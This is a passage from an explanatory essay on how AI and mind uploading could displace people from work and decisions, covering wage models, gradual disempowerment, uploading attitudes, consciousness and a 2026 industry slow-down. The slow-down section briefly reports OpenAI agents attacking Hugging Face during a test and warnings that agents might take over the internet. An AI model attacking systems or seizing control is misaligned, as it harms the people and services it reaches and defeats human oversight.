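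| Production and distribution | Little recent AI | Most work that older machines don't do |
| Ownership and company boards | None in law | Hold all formal authority |

The newer kinds of AI have barely changed physical work. Only 3% of McKinsey's respondents reported scaling up AI agents in manufacturing, compared with 12% in information technology, and Bonney and colleagues found that distribution, production and sourcing were the functions least likely to use AI. Factory robots have welded cars for decades, but people still do much of the lifting, fitting and repair. Driving is a partial exception. By spring 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in driverless cars, though that is a tiny fraction of all journeys.

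Formal authority has not moved to machines. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every corporate director to be a natural person. A director who always voted as an AI system advised would have handed over the decision in practice, but none of these surveys measured how often that happens.

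## Would economic competition push people out of production and decisions?

Competition can push people out of jobs even if nobody decides that machines should run the economy. If one firm gets the same work from a machine for less, its rivals have to match its costs or lose customers. This is a strong reason to expect lower pay for any task that machines can do completely, but a weaker reason to expect people to lose control, because they could still own the machines, vote, and agree on limits.

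### How a machine's price limits a wage

Suppose an AI system needs two hours on a chip to do what a clerk does in one hour, and a chip-hour rents for $3. The employer can then buy an hour's worth of the clerk's work for $6, so the clerk can't charge much more than that for long. If the rental price halves, the limit falls to $3. In general,

w ≤ c × p,

where w is the hourly wage, c is the number of chip-hours that replace an hour of human work and p is the price of a chip-hour. Better software lowers c and cheaper hardware lowers p.

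The limit on what the clerk can charge depends on the full cost of using the machine, including the time people spend checking and correcting its work. If the chips cost $6 for each hour's output and correcting it takes $10 worth of someone's time, the clerk can charge up to $16. Halving the chip price only lowers the limit to $13. The cost of checking and correction may be one reason why most firms that use AI still use it to help their staff. For an uploaded person the limit would hardly matter yet, since an emulation would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run at today's prices.

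The limit applies to individual tasks, and most jobs combine several. A clerk might spend half her day on paperwork and the other half calming angry customers, which the machine can't do. Once the machine handles the paperwork, she may even earn more, because she can help twice as many people. Her wage is safe as long as machines can't do some valuable part of her job.

### Paid work that doesn't pay enough

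Even if machines were better at everything, people could still find work because of what economists call comparative advantage. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin use a comparison between people and ants to explain that an AGI could gain by trading with much weaker creatures, because doing any task itself would take time it could use for something else.

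Suppose an hour on a chip can produce either 10 legal reports or 20 processed invoices, while a person can produce 1 report or 10 invoices in an hour. The chip is better at both. But in the time each takes to process an invoice, the chip could write half a report and the person only a tenth of one. The economy therefore produces most if the chip writes reports and the person processes invoices. As long as chips are scarce, somebody will pay the person to do that.

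The person's hour saves half a chip-hour, so at $3 a chip-hour they can earn at most $1.50 an hour, or $3,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues more generally that comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade but not a wage that buys enough food. If a chip-hour were worth $100, because the reports were so valuable, the same person could earn up to $50 an hour. So for people to live on these wages, computing has to stay expensive compared with food and housing, not just scarce.

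One could reply that machines would make food and housing cheaper too. Barnett's answer is that some inputs, such as land, don't increase however much anyone invests. He uses a standard model in which output is

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1.

Here L is labour, whether human or machine, K is capital such as factories and railways, W is land and A is the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. For illustration, let a be 0.6, b 0.3 and c 0.1. If AI multiplies labour and capital by 100 but land stays the same, the wage falls by 37%. If factories and railways can't expand either, it falls by 84%. Better technology could make up for this if A rose 1.6-fold in the first case and 6.3-fold in the second.

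In the past, wages had a floor because people who earned too little to live on died or had fewer children, and the resulting shortage of workers pushed pay back up. If machines can replace people completely, the floor becomes the cost of running a machine, which may be lower than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He thinks technology may well keep wages up at first, but not forever, because even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument about the very long run, but it doesn't support the 20-year figure, which depends on AI workers multiplying much faster than the factories, power lines and inventions that would keep them productive.

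### Workers who can copy themselves

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion about wages three decades earlier, but he was writing about uploaded people. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) assumes that engineers learn to copy brains before they learn to design human-level AI. In that case, human skill is still valuable, and uploads are the cheapest way to get more of it.

His example is an uploaded contract lawyer. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her possessions and owe money for its hardware, but could begin work immediately because it already knows the law. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. If lawyers earn $200 an hour and she would accept life on $10 an hour, with loan repayments coming out of that, she and her copies will keep agreeing to be copied until the wage falls to about $10. Lawyers who want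 $50, including other uploads, lose their work. A few people like her are enough to push the wage down this far, as long as they don't conspire to keep it up.

The process also changes who the workers are, because uploads willing to work for little make the most copies, and the copies inherit their attitudes much more exactly than children inherit their parents'. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people to lend to. Hanson expected wages to fall towards subsistence, which for an upload means the cost of hardware, energy and enough rest to stay productive. He developed the idea at length in *The Age of Em* (2016). *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as an economy too fast for biological people to compete in, where most workers are short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals.

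Hanson expected total wealth to rise, and thought that people who owned shares in the companies that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. Uploads who chose not to copy themselves could also do very well. *Racing toward the spike* (Broderick, 2004) quotes him as saying that such a person might turn "an initial nest egg into fabulous wealth". For those who would lose out, Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, though he admitted that, counted per copy, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

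Hanson argued that low pay wouldn't be bad from the copies' point of view, since their choices showed that they preferred many poorer copies to one richer one. In an exchange with Hanson (2000), *Re: Upload Economics*, Hal Finney objected that each upload that copies itself pushes down the wages of the others, so they may all end up with an outcome that none of them wanted. Overfishing works the same way. Employers gain what the workers lose, so total wealth needn't fall, but copies who own no shares get none of that gain.

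The uploads could stop the fall in wages by agreeing to limit copying, if they could enforce the agreement everywhere. Hanson doubted that anyone could, because without a world government or strong treaties some country would allow unrestricted copying. His conclusion therefore depends on copying being cheap and impossible to restrict. It also depends on uploads arriving before comparable AI, which now looks unlikely. If AI comes first, wages may still fall, but the cheap labour will come from AI rather than from copies of human minds.

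### Helpers first, replacements later

Machines have mostly raised wages so far, and any theory of why they will lower wages has to explain this. In his 2001 growth model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson compares workers to horses. Carriages made horses more useful, and then cars replaced horses. As long as computers do only some jobs, better computers raise the value of the jobs that people still do. Once computers can do those jobs too, people have to compete with them on price.

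In the simplest version, total labour is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U. At first machine workers are too expensive and U is zero. The wage is then

w = αY / H,

where Y is total output and α, set at 0.25, measures how strongly output depends on labour. Pay rises as output per person rises. Once machine workers are worth buying, investors can put their money into either those or ordinary computers, so the two must earn the same return. This ties the wage to the price of a computer, P:

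w = (i + g) × P,

where i is the interest rate and g is the rate at which computers get cheaper. An owner needs to earn interest and also cover the machine's loss of value. If the price of computers halves every two years and interest rates are steady, so does the wage.

Hanson also tried a version in which people keep some jobs because customers want to be served by a human. The last column below follows from his figures, with the human population growing by 1.5% a year.

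| Stage | Growth of output | Output doubles every | Human wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only help | 4.3% a year | 16 years | rise about 2.8% a year |
| Machines can do every job | 45% a year | 18 months | halve every 2 years |
| As above, but some jobs stay human (α = 0.05) | 31% a year | 27 months | double about every 28 months |

A small change in one assumption turns collapsing wages into rapidly rising ones. Even then, if α dropped from 0.25 to 0.05 overnight and output didn't jump, pay would first fall to a fifth of its old level and take between five and six years to recover.

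People pay extra for human work. Fans watch chess grandmasters although computers play better, and live concerts cost more than recordings. But Hanson's result requires spending on human service to keep growing as fast as the whole economy, so the people or machines with the money must keep buying it. Software that owned a company would have no obvious reason to prefer a human waiter. The preference may also be weak where quality matters most, since few parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child just because a machine had made it.

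The growth rates in the table are much less reliable than the predicted direction of wages. Hanson assumed that factories and computers could appear instantly and never wear out, which makes the rates too high. He also left out any effect of machine workers on research, and including it would raise the rates further.

### When computing does the essential work

A newer model, in Restrepo's *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), makes computing power the centre of the economy. It defines AGI as knowing how to do all valuable work with computers, and assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, is necessary for continued growth. Supplementary work, which might include crafts and hospitality, is valuable, but the economy can keep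 growing without it.

He concludes that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. If machines made all the steel and people handled all the deliveries, steel output would keep growing while deliveries stayed fixed, and the extra steel would pile up unless machines made deliveries too. Some supplementary work could stay entirely human, because automating it wouldn't be worth the computing.

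In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and all workers are alike, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + cH),

where Q is the total supply of computing, H is the number of workers, c is the computing needed to replace one of them and A is the output from each unit of computing. A worker earns A × c, the value of the computing that he or she saves. That amount stays fixed while Q grows, so labour's share of income, cH / (Q + cH), shrinks towards zero.

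On Restrepo's own figures, this could take decades. He estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have between 8,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as all the machines. Computing grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. At that pace the machines would need 35 to 62 years to match the brains, and only then would labour's share fall to half under the formula. This would happen sooner if computing grew faster, or if software could do a job with much less computing than a brain uses.

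Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. If a small group of workers left the AGI economy for a zone without AI and worked as they do today, they would produce as much as they earn today. But if the AGI economy already uses everyone as productively as possible, their move can't raise total output, so they must earn at least that much in the AGI economy.

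This proof works only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he thinks the danger is limited because AGI would help to expand supplies of both. He and Barnett therefore disagree less than it seems. Wages hold up if land and energy are plentiful, but may fall if they are not. Even if wages fell, wages and rents together would be higher than before in Restrepo's model, which helps people who own land but not their tenants.

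Some workers can also lose heavily even when the total rises. If a shortage of computing limits automation, machines take over gradually and workers have time to move to other work. But if computing is already plentiful and software is the limit, a new program can automate the last task that only people could do, across a whole occupation at once. Pay in that occupation then drops suddenly to the cost of the computing, however many years its members spent in training.

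### Who checks the machines?

In Restrepo's account, workers compete with machines to do tasks. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the scarce work will instead be checking what machines have done. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of automating a task falls much faster than the cost of verifying the result. Verification takes human time, and some results, such as whether a bridge design was sound, take years to appear.

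Checking AI systems' work could keep many people employed, but only if somebody wants to pay for it. Suppose an AI system drafts contracts for a few cents each, and a lawyer needs 15 minutes, or $50 of her time, to check one. If one contract in a hundred contains a mistake that costs $10,000, and she would catch it, checking saves $100 on average, which is more than it costs. But if the firm can leave its customers to bear 70% of the damage, checking saves the firm only $30, so it will skip the lawyer. A law that made the firm pay for all the damage would give it a reason to hire her again. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules for this reason.

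They also expect fewer people to be good at checking the machines' work. People learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work when they are young, and firms are automating that work first. Meanwhile, senior staff write down what they know in a form that can train their replacements. These choices make sense for the firms and people making them, but they leave fewer people able to judge the machines later.

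One objection is that machines can check each other. Catalini and colleagues warn that similar systems may share the same blind spots, which is a real risk. But people miss errors too, and a machine only has to miss fewer for the same money to replace them as checkers. The software company that had AI review most of its new code did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, though this is only one firm. People would remain necessary as checkers only if checking stayed harder to automate than the work itself, and in mathematics and some programming it is already no harder.

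### If institutions no longer needed people

Losing paid work doesn't have to mean losing control. Retired people, for example, still vote and own a lot of property. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is less reassuring than it seems, because the institutions that protect pensioners still depend on people who work.

In their account, institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human labour and thought to function, which limits how badly they can treat everyone. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an institution that could run without people.

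In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to paying workers. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers' money comes mostly from work. If AI systems did the work, less money would reach people, and their tastes would have less influence on what the economy produced. Competition would also affect decisions inside firms, because a company that waits for a manager to approve each purchase loses business to one that lets software decide.

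Governments depend on people for taxes, and for soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. By contrast, they cite the need for educated workers as one reason South Korea and Taiwan became democracies. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have less to fear from an unhappy population.

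The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could spread ideas without this check. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, the moody personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could easily be led into the same behaviour. The harm was small, but the behaviour spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

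Kulveit and colleagues think that even a well-functioning government that tries to correct the economy can end up moving the problem from the economy to politics. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Companies enriched by AI can also spend some of their profits lobbying against the taxes.

They distinguish two outcomes. In the first, people might stay comfortable but have less and less say in what happens, much as many Indigenous artists in North America now have better tools and wider audiences while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In the second, machines might outbid people for land and energy until some people could no longer afford necessities. The first outcome would lead to the second only under the same scarcity that Barnett's argument about wages depends on.

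### Could owners and voters hold on?

Oil states are weaker evidence than they appear. Norway was already a stable democracy when drillers found its large oil fields in 1969, and it still is one. Money that doesn't come from taxpayers seems most dangerous where citizens already had little power. But Norway's government still taxes wages and needs human soldiers and civil servants, so nobody has yet seen what happens when all three disappear at once.

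The claim that competition will push people out of decisions inside firms is also too strong as a general rule. Waiting for human approval is a serious handicap in share trading, but a firm loses very little when its board takes a week to decide where to build a factory. A firm could leave its ten largest decisions each year to people and automate nearly everything else without its customers noticing any difference in price. It would be harder to ensure that those people understood what they were approving.

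*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment, that technology keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose their influence. Chip factories and power grids need working courts, trained engineers and peaceful trade, which a society that was breaking down might fail to provide. The decline in people's influence could then stop itself, though unpleasantly. This objection no longer holds if machines can maintain everything they depend on, but no present system comes close to doing so.

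Owning shares can protect people if their labour loses its value, because nobody has to employ a shareholder. Hanson relied on this when he advised people to diversify their savings. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge (2025), who points out that the English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A modern investor can avoid part of their mistake by holding a small piece of every company instead of concentrating wealth in land. Shares have value only while courts enforce them, though, so ownership can't protect people from a state that no longer needs them.

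Governments could also limit the competition. Kulveit and colleagues list rules that require human oversight of important decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and restrictions on AI systems owning property. They regard these mostly as stopgaps, because firms gain more by evading a rule the more money it costs them, and countries that refuse to adopt it may become the richest and strongest. That reasoning is sound if each country acts alone. But a country would no longer fall behind by keeping people in charge if an agreement covered the main producers of AI and each could verify it. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if coordination keeps failing for as long as people still have the power to attempt it.

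### Selection against whatever does not pay

Bostrom took the argument furthest in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He asked what would happen over a long time to minds that could copy and redesign themselves. People spend much of their lives on things like humour, music, friendship and games. These may have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they needn't help an upload earn money. Minds that dropped them could spend more on making copies, and after enough generations most minds would lack them.

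In one of Bostrom's scenarios, only hard and joyless work remains. In another, uploads replace parts of their own thinking with efficient standard modules, bought from specialists, until no complete person is left. The economy might still grow and produce marvels. In *Superintelligence*, he later described such a world as a Disneyland with no children.

The process can be slow, and it need not make anyone poor. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 30% a year on it. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its income on pleasure, so its wealth grows by 27% a year. After 30 years the first group is twice as rich as the second. After a century it is ten times as rich, and the second group's share of total wealth has fallen from a half to about 9%. Yet the second group is vastly richer than when it started. It is harmed only if the two groups have to compete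 for something in fixed supply, such as land, or if the richer group stops respecting the poorer one's property.

Pleasure might also be useful enough to survive competition. Uploads that never rested or joked might work badly with others, and Bostrom considered whether art and other displays that take a lot of effort could survive as a way of showing off one's abilities. He didn't think anyone should count on this, because selection would favour whatever form of rest or display used the fewest resources, and we might not value that form.

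His remedy was to end the competition through a "singleton", his word for a world order with a single highest authority, which could be a democratic world government or a set of rules that everyone could enforce. It could tax the minds that only reproduce and support those that also enjoy their lives. A bad singleton could be worse than the competition, because no one could flee to a rival. A good one would be easiest to set up early. In the example, the group that spends money on pleasure controls half of all wealth in the first year, but less than a tenth a century later.

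## Which social and political pressures push towards machines, and which hold back?

Competition over wages and profit can move work to machines, but it gives a living person little reason to become one. People who want to outlive their bodies do have a reason. Military rivalry and attachment to AI companions also push towards machines, and staying out becomes a disadvantage once enough other people have joined. Religious and moral objections, distrust, and laws that require a human decision slow the shift. In 2026 two of the leading AI companies slowed some of their own work.

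### The wish to outlive the body

In Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?*, a journalist asked a married couple whether they would upload their brains and live forever as human-machine hybrids. The husband, a 42-year-old doctor and researcher, immediately said yes because he wanted to see what his research led to and what the world would be like in 10,000 years. His wife said "No way" and called death part of life.

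People who share the husband's wish can't buy an upload, but they can pay to have their brains preserved. Alcor, in Arizona, and the Cryonics Institute, in Michigan, cool their clients after legal death and store them in liquid nitrogen. Tomorrow Bio, in Berlin, offers a similar service in Europe. In recent years Alcor has asked for at least $80,000 for a brain and $220,000 for a whole body, which many clients cover with life insurance. Nectome, an American start-up, uses chemicals to stabilise the brain's structure before cooling it. This approach won the 2018 prize for preserving a pig's brain. That year MIT Technology Review reported that 25 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, had each paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join Nectome's waiting list.

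Cryonics companies have preserved only about 500 people since 1967, while some 60 million people now die every year. Price and doubt about the method probably explain part of this low uptake. It shows that few people act on the wish to avoid death when the method is unproven, but it is weak evidence about what they would do if a neighbour had already survived the procedure.

A cheaper product imitates the person instead. ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) describes "mindclones", conscious software avatars that the futurist Martine Rothblatt argued for in a 2014 book, and notes that only unconscious versions exist. A grieving family may value an unconscious version, but it cannot fulfil a customer's hope of waking up.

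### Approving of someone else's upload

Michael Laakasuo, a psychologist at the University of Helsinki, has led most of the experiments on what people think of uploading. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), he, Sundvall and colleagues gave 1,007 people a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one, and his brain's functions are copied to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated nine statements, such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way", from 1 to 7.

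Average approval was 4.58 among people who thought the mind ends at death, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. The middle of the scale is 4, so even the believers were close to neutral. People who felt more strongly that their own lives mattered approved a little less, but that feeling accounted for under 4% of the variation in approval.

About two-thirds of the participants were atheists or agnostics, far more than in most populations, but correcting for this changes little. If 70% of people believed in an afterlife and the rest were split evenly between the other two groups, average approval would fall from 4.2 to 4.1.

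Disgust also influenced people's views of uploading. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues ran four studies with 952 people in total for *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* Those who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more, as did older people. Those who feared death or knew a lot of science fiction approved more. The findings held whether the mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. Laakasuo and Rodríguez Hannikainen (2021) found in *The dark path to eternal life* that Machiavellian people, who are more willing to manipulate others, also approved more. If they were also more willing to upload first, the early uploads might be an unusually calculating group.

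All these answers are about a stranger in a story where the procedure works, so a reader can think the scientist did nothing wrong and still never want to do the same.

Good polls on whether people would upload themselves are scarce, but in November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about a milder step, computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be a good idea for society and 56% thought it would be a bad one, but 20% said they would definitely or probably want a chip themselves. At least 7% therefore wanted a chip without thinking widespread use would be good for society.

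Pew's surveys show that AI use can grow even as public concern about it rises. The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34%.

Public opinion should matter more for uploading than for work, because people can refuse to upload themselves but often have no such choice about work. In December 2022, 71% of 11,004 American adults told Pew they opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, and 7% were in favour. But employers choose how to hire, and an applicant who objects can only look elsewhere.

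### Weapons that leave no time to ask

Militaries would have a reason to automate even if machines cost more than soldiers, because some attacks arrive too fast for people to respond. Suppose a missile comes over a ship's horizon 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second it arrives in 90 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in 30. If the crew needs 40 seconds to identify it, consult an officer and fire, they can stop the slower missile but not the faster one. Many warships therefore carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, which gives opponents a reason to build even faster missiles.

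A human operator who has no time to think doesn't help much. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border mistook a British Tornado aircraft for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they trusted the system's classification.

Decisions that allow more time are easier to keep under human control. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even where speed matters, military rivalry moves only work into machines, not people, because an army that wants faster decisions can buy software and doesn't need to upload its officers' minds.

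Rivalry between states also makes governments reluctant to slow AI research, which matters more for the long-term outcome than any single weapon.

### Companions, and the cost of staying out

Some people become attached to an AI system and want it to continue. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users who thought of the older model as a friend protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. The protest delayed the model's removal by about six months, but the decision remained OpenAI's, and the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

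Attachment of this kind moves part of a person's social life to a machine while the person stays biological. If it became common enough to influence elections, voters might demand legal protection for the systems they cared about. Such protection would make it easier for machines to succeed humans, but it would not help people upload their minds.

A network effect occurs when each person who joins something makes it more attractive to others, or makes staying out more costly. Suppose someone gains b from joining regardless of what others do, gains a further v × x when a share x of other people have joined, and pays a cost c. Joining is worthwhile once

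x > (c − b) / v.

If b is 10, c is 60 and v is 100, this person stays out until half of the others have joined, and then joins without having changed their mind about anything.

In Sweden, for example, the share of people who had used cash for their most recent purchase fell from 39% in 2010 to 9% in 2020, according to central bank surveys. As fewer customers carried cash, more shops stopped accepting it, and people who still preferred it had fewer places to spend it.

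Delegating work to AI could spread in the same way. If most companies let software negotiate their contracts in seconds, a company that took a week would lose deals even with customers who liked dealing with people. Dying people would give up the least by uploading, since they are about to lose their bodies anyway. Their families and colleagues might follow. But an upload could still talk to biological friends through a screen, so v might be small unless uploads ran much faster than brains and found ordinary conversation unbearably slow. Today's polls measure attitudes when x is zero, so they would be poor predictors of behaviour after many people had moved.

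### Objections and legal duties

Moral disgust can fade as a technology becomes familiar. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* notes that people once argued fiercely over spectacles, and that the disgust some people feel at devices inside the body doesn't generally extend to pacemakers. Brain implants could become acceptable in the same way, because they begin as treatment for paralysis. Uploading is a harder case because scanning the brain destroys it, whereas a pacemaker keeps the patient's body alive.

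The law is also a much stronger barrier to uploading than to automation. In most countries, destroying a living person's brain by scanning it would count as homicide, even with consent. In 2018 Nectome hoped to operate under California's assisted-dying law, which would restrict its service to the terminally ill.

When work is automated, the law usually requires only that a person make or review the final decision. European Union data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary.

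An employer can satisfy a rule requiring human involvement in decisions by having a clerk approve everything the software recommends. The EU's highest court partly closed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Rules like these can preserve a human role for a long time, but they don't stop software from doing the rest of the job.

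### The slow-down of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company announced a pause.

The companies' behaviour changed after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at a "real competitive cost".

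That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that a more capable group of agents like those in the July attack might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to coordinate the pace, and the United States to seek agreement with China. His essay linked to an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting, and thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

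Governments did less to slow AI. China called the proposed slow-down a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. At the end of September, he and the heads of leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord may make accidents less likely, but it does not limit how capable AI can become.

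On 30 November both companies went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wanted legislation, though he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Under the proposal, regulators could extend the wait and block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.

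Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and the company had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the announcement. The delay is costly, but new shareholders will expect the company to keep growing.

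A six-week delay is short even at the current pace of AI progress. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months and the whole delay carries through to release, Anthropic's models will handle tasks about 23% shorter on a given date than they would have without the delay. Six weeks is also only about 0.5% of the roughly 22 years that today's selected embryos would need to grow up.

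The proposed waiting period would slow AI progress more. Suppose a company produces a new generation every six months and the rule adds three months to each. The doubling time would rise from 3.6 to 5.4 months, and AI would reach tasks that take a person a year of work in spring 2029 instead of mid-2028. The actual delay could be shorter, because people and older models could work on the successor during the wait, or longer if regulators extended the wait.

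### A limit relative to people

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Enhancing people would therefore permit more capable machines, though genetic enhancement would take decades to raise the limits.

The company wants to set thresholds using perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

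perplexity = e^(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

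Perplexity is also a poor way to compare machines with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even quite small language models were better than people at predicting the next piece of text. A limit based on that comparison alone would have stopped AI years ago, before it could do most office work. OpenAI would still need to choose another measure of human ability, and it hasn't said where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

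### How long could one country slow down?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field in order to improve its standards also encourages others to race.

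ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more hopeful about what the United States could do alone. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, their Chinese rivals would also have to wait longer to learn from them. The United States might therefore lose only part of its lead in a moderate slow-down.

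On ChinaTalk's figures, the United States could probably delay AI development by itself for months without losing its lead, which counters the claim that any delay would put China ahead. The figures don't support a delay of many years, because Chinese companies could eventually overtake a stationary rival through their own research, though a shortage of chips might slow them. Enhanced people would need decades to grow up, and a delay that long is possible only with an agreement that China also keeps.

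So far, the pressures holding back the move towards machines have slowed it without changing its direction. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after its September pause, and Anthropic plans to begin training its next model in January. Neither company has proposed taking back work that AI already does. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and acting on that promise would be a change of direction. For now, though, OpenAI itself judges when control is at risk.

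## Would minds on machines be conscious, and would an uploaded person survive?

Even if an upload talked, remembered and joked exactly as the original person did, it might not be conscious, and it might not be the same person. These are separate questions, because an upload could be conscious and still be somebody else. Identical twins, for example, are both conscious, but if one dies, she doesn't live on because her sister does.

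A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there probably is for a bat but not for a stone. Neuroscientists have found patterns of brain activity that accompany consciousness in people, but they don't agree on why, and they have no instrument that detects experience directly. Asking an upload whether it is conscious wouldn't help, because if it copied everything that makes the original person say "I'm conscious", it would say the same whether or not it was.

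Functionalists believe that having a mind depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of, so they expect a sufficiently detailed emulation to be conscious. Biological naturalists believe that consciousness depends on properties of living matter that computation alone lacks. If they are right, an upload on ordinary chips would experience nothing.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

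The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sides with the functionalists. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but nobody knows how neurons could be either, so our ignorance gives no reason to favour neurons. His main argument is a thought experiment:

1. A tiny device studies one neuron until it can respond to every input exactly as the neuron does, and then takes its place.
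2. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the rest of the brain carries on unchanged, and so does the person's behaviour.
3. More devices replace the other neurons one at a time until none is left. At every stage the person still says that she sees colours and feels pain.
4. She was conscious at the start, so her experience must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or remained throughout.

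If consciousness vanished suddenly as devices replaced neurons one by one, a single neuron among 86 billion would make the difference between a full inner life and none. The devices could then replace that neuron in smaller pieces, until the difference depended on a few molecules. Real brains don't seem so fragile. Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997) estimated that adults lose about 85,000 neurons a day from the outer layer of the brain.

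Gradual fading sounds more natural, but halfway through, she might see only shades of grey and still sincerely praise the red of a sunset. Chalmers finds it hard to accept that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about her own experience and never notice, so he concludes that her experience most probably remains.

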